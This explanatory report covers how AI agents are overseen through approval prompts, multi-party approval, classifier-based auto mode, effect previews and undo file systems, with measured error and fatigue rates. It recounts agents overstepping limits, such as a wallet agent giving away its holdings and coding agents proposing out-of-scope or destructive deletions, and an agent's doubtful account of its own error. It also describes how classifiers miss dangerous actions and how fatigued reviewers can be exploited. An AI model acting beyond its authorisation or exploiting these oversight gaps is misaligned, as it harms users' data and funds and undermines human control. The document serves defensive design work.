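### An agent that gave away its holdings

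On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. The agent's goal was to turn this into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Two days later, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a small amount of the Solana network's cryptocurrency, to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent instead sent him all it held of a joke currency named after the agent.

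Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $442,000, largely because the coins' price changed. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values the coins at $250,000 when they were transferred and reports that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers.

There are two explanations of the mistake:

- The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) blames a crash that erased the agent's memory of its balance. The agent then took all the coins in the wallet for a recent purchase.
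- Cointelegraph's *OpenAI employee's AI agent 'accidentally' sent $442K to beggar* mentions a theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 coins but misread the units and sent 52.4 million.

At the reported valuations, 52,439 coins would have been worth roughly $250 to $440. If the second explanation is right, one field was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The agent posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", which doesn't fit the request for 4 SOL or this explanation very well. Like the PocketOS agent's explanation, the post is weak evidence of what went wrong.

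An expected-balance field, like the one in the earlier payment call, would have helped in only one of these cases. An agent that had misread the units would have expected to keep nearly all its coins, so the receiver would have seen a contradiction. An agent that had mistaken its whole balance for a recent purchase would have correctly expected to have nothing left, so the field would not have revealed the mistake.

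AP2's limits would have stopped the transfer under either explanation if the wallet had enforced them. With Pash present, a screen showing the dollar value would have made the mistake obvious. With Pash absent, a limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer. A list of approved payees would have blocked both the transfer and the small gift to a stranger.

In practice, the protocol would have been hard to apply. AP2 is built around purchases, in which a shop signs the basket, but a gift involves no shop. Its limits use the three-letter codes of official currencies, and a joke currency has no such code. More importantly, the agent could send coins from the wallet on its own, so it could ignore a mandate unless something between it and the blockchain checked for one.

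A 2-of-3 wallet could enforce the limit. One key would belong to the agent, one to a simple program that refuses to sign anything over $500, and one to Pash. The agent and the program could make small payments without waiting for Pash. Larger payments would require Pash's signature and one other. The program would have to read the amount from the transaction itself and get the price from a separate source, or it might repeat the agent's mistake about units. It would also need a daily limit, because the agent could otherwise give away the same amount in many $500 payments.

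### Approval teams at AWS

Cloud companies offer similar rules for dangerous administrative actions. In AWS's version, called multi-party approval, an administrator invites a team, which becomes active only when every invited person has accepted (AWS, *What is Multi-party approval?*). When someone requests a protected operation, the approvers receive an email and vote. The request ends when enough of them have approved or denied it, or when it times out (AWS, *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*).

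In AWS's main example, a company keeps backups in a specially protected vault, and the team must approve before anyone can open them from another account to recover data. Approval makes sense here because whoever gets access to the backups may be able to read all the company's data. The vault prevents deletion separately, with a lock that keeps each backup until its retention period ends. Like Railway's 48-hour delay, the lock works without anyone having to recognize a bad request.

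Since 27 May 2026, each approver has also had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The code helps confirm who is voting, but not whether that person has understood the request. It also goes to the same mailbox as the original notification, so an intruder who controls the mailbox gets both, but would still need the approver's AWS login.

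Waiting for several approvals delays a recovery. Suppose that three approvers respond independently, each after an hour on average, and that someone who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to do so at any moment. The first response then arrives after 20 minutes on average, the second after 50 and the third after 110, so a 2-of-3 rule would add an average of 50 minutes. This would have mattered little to PocketOS, which was offline for more than a day, but it could be expensive for an online shop.

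AWS's emergency procedure still requires the team's approval. If attackers may have taken over the main account, the company makes its request from a separate recovery account, and the team votes on it. AWS advises managing the team in a second organization, so that an intruder in the first can't interfere with it. Changes to the team require the team's own approval, which stops a rogue administrator from filling it with accomplices. But if too many approvers have left the company, the rest may be unable to approve a recovery or even replacement approvers. AWS therefore recommends regularly checking that enough approvers are active, and testing the whole recovery process before an emergency.

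A company could apply the same rule to its agents by requiring two people to approve the deletion of a production database. Both should see the database's name, its environment and when it was last used. Such deletions are seldom urgent, so a delay of 50 minutes would do little harm.

Releasing new software is different because it happens often and may be urgent, for example when it closes a security hole. One person could be allowed to restore the previous version, while a release that permanently changes stored data would need two approvals. Routine releases that the company can easily undo may not need a second person. Requiring two signatures for each would create many requests, and people who receive too many tend to approve them without reading.

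## What permission prompts cost in coding agents

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how carefully people answer frequent approval requests, because an agent may ask dozens of times in one session. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it edited a file or ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

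A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. But many had stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

### A classifier in place of the user

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model approves actions on the user's behalf. It works as follows:

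1. Claude Code allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. The second model, called a classifier, receives most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither the agent nor injected text can easily talk it into approval.
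3. The classifier answers with a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action and decides again.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

If the token in step 3 allows the action, no further check follows. One wrong token there could let a dangerous command through, though the agent would also have to propose one. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

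| Error | Actions tested | First token only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an action that exceeded the user's request | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing an attempt to send data outside | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step makes needless blocks about 20 times rarer but roughly triples the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

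Error rates are much higher when the user's request is vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on requests such as deleting old files for a range of tickets, which didn't specify whose files to delete. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended scope and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code approved even larger shares of the out-of-scope actions (78 of 84 and 28 of 35, respectively).

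In 132 of these 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, so the checker had no access to it. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the rule added to the request, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its needless blocks from 42% to 2%. They also reran the whole tasks with the rules included, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

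### Approval fatigue

Earlier research had shown that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. Anthropic tested whether this happens with permission prompts by hiring 1,053 people for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

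The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode. Still, the fall within a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

The same figures show that a person would have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so using both checks would still have missed 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16.

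Code review shows a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. Agents may have improved over time, but the study links the change to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date.

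In a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

Fewer prompts do not always make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Those asked about only ten actions, which a model had selected and which included all seven, blocked 53.9%. Eighteen prompts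 may be too few to cause much fatigue. In both groups, more than a third of participants approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, which was not part of the task.

### A cost model for confirmations

The cost of a confirmation policy has two parts, the time people spend reviewing and the harm that gets past them:

review time = *n* × *t*

harmful actions that go through = *N* × *f* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

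Here *N* is the number of actions, *n* the number that people review, *t* the time per review, *f* the share of actions that are irreversible, *e* the share of those that are wrong and *c* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one. The example uses these assumptions:

- An agent takes 1,000 actions a day for 250 days, so *N* is 250,000.
- The irreversible share is 0.8%, the figure Anthropic reported for its customers' tool calls.
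- One irreversible action in 100 is wrong. This rate is purely illustrative.
- A review takes 7.9 seconds when people confirm everything and 12 seconds when they confirm only selected actions, as in Yan's experiment.
- Reviewers catch 5% of wrong actions when they confirm everything, because nearly every prompt comes after the fiftieth of the day. They catch 17% when they see only eight prompts a day. Both rates come from Anthropic's testers.

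The agent then takes 2,000 irreversible actions a year, of which 20 are wrong.

| Policy | Prompts per day | Review time per year | Wrong actions caught | Wrong actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Confirm everything | 1,000 | 549 hours | 1 | 19 |
| Confirm only irreversible actions | 8 | 6.7 hours | 3.4 | 16.6 |

Confirming every action takes 549 hours for each harmful action prevented, while confirming only irreversible actions takes about two hours. The comparison leaves out the effort of repairing mistakes in reversible actions and the time an agent spends waiting for an answer.

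The result depends on the catch rates. With the rates from Yan's short session, confirming everything would catch 11.9 wrong actions, and the selective policy would catch 10.8. Catching one more wrong action would then take over 540 additional hours, which might be worthwhile if each accident could destroy a company's data.

The selective policy also needs software that recognizes irreversible actions. Yan's classifier for tools let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. With a similar miss rate, the selective policy would catch 2.9 wrong actions instead of 3.4. Confirming every action would catch more only if the software missed more than about 70% of irreversible actions.

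Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires gradually. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and the catch rate then falls to 20% by the 65th. In a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 let 57% through. These results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of people, and the assumed fresh reviewer, who never errs, is far better than Anthropic's testers were. Turan also shows that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many routine ones.

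### Showing the effect instead of the command

Even with few prompts, a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands is a weak safeguard. One likely reason for the low catch rate is that prompts usually show the command and ask whether to proceed, but the command may not reveal what it will do. `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains, so it may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A database command that deletes old bookings may remove 12 rows or 40,000.

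A better prompt would show the resolved effect, such as "delete 40,000 of 40,200 bookings from the production database". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER that obtains such information by running the command first:

1. Software saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
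3. It lists the files that changed, any protected files the command read and any attempts to connect to the outside.
4. A separate model compares this list with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. If not, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The command runs only once, so the changes that remain are exactly the approved ones. This ties approval to the changes more tightly than approving the command's text would.

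In one test, the user asked for `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model reviewing the command blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

The researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, keeping the same agent and approving model. On tasks with destructive code hidden in ordinary tools, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In these tasks, by design, the command doesn't reveal the harm, so the improvement on ordinary work is probably smaller. On a broader benchmark, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds.

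Predicting a command's effects was less useful than observing them. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks when it estimated the effects from the command and its referenced files, but 1.0% when it had the observed effects.

These experiments used a model as the approver, so they don't show how much more a person would catch. The method also can't show effects outside the sandbox, so the PocketOS agent's request would have appeared only as an attempt to contact Railway. For a remote deletion or a payment, the service receiving the request has to describe the effect from its own records.

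### Confirmation, or limits and undo

Some people argue that a person should confirm every consequential action. Anthropic partly agrees and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person may also know an unwritten rule, such as whose files the agent may delete. Attackers have also targeted automatic approval since it became the default. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports an attack that its discoverer says works 80% of the time.

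Others would replace most prompts with narrow permissions, sandboxes and undo. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)|

Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because users had switched permission prompts off, and sometimes because the prompt didn't show what the action would do. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly unrecoverable.

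YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user commits them. The agent sees what each command changed and can undo those changes. YoloFS prompts the user only for access to sensitive locations, and the user reviews the remaining changes together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code's ordinary prompts, with almost the same success rate. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent undid the damage in eight, and in the other three, the user had yet to decide whether to commit the changes.

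When Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS on their broader benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval at all. This was partly because undo does not help once information has left the computer, such as a password the agent has sent.

The evidence favours limits and undo for local file changes, where a prompt adds little. Confirmation is more useful for actions that reach outside the sandbox and can't be undone, such as payments, emails and remote deletions. Even there, a narrower credential or a delayed deletion can remove the need for a prompt, as either could have at PocketOS.

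According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code users can make this distinction by writing a rule that requires approval for certain tools in every mode, including auto mode. Claude Code also requires approval by default for certain deletions of critical folders. A rule that matches a command's text could have missed the Prisma reset, so the receiver should enforce the most important confirmations.

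A company can test whether its reviewers still pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. With eight real prompts a day, one harmless fake request a week would add little work. It would also address the concern Goldberg raised in his comments on Phobos 1, that safety checks are exercised too rarely. If reviewers approved most of the fakes, the company would have good reason to restrict the agent's permissions instead of adding more prompts.
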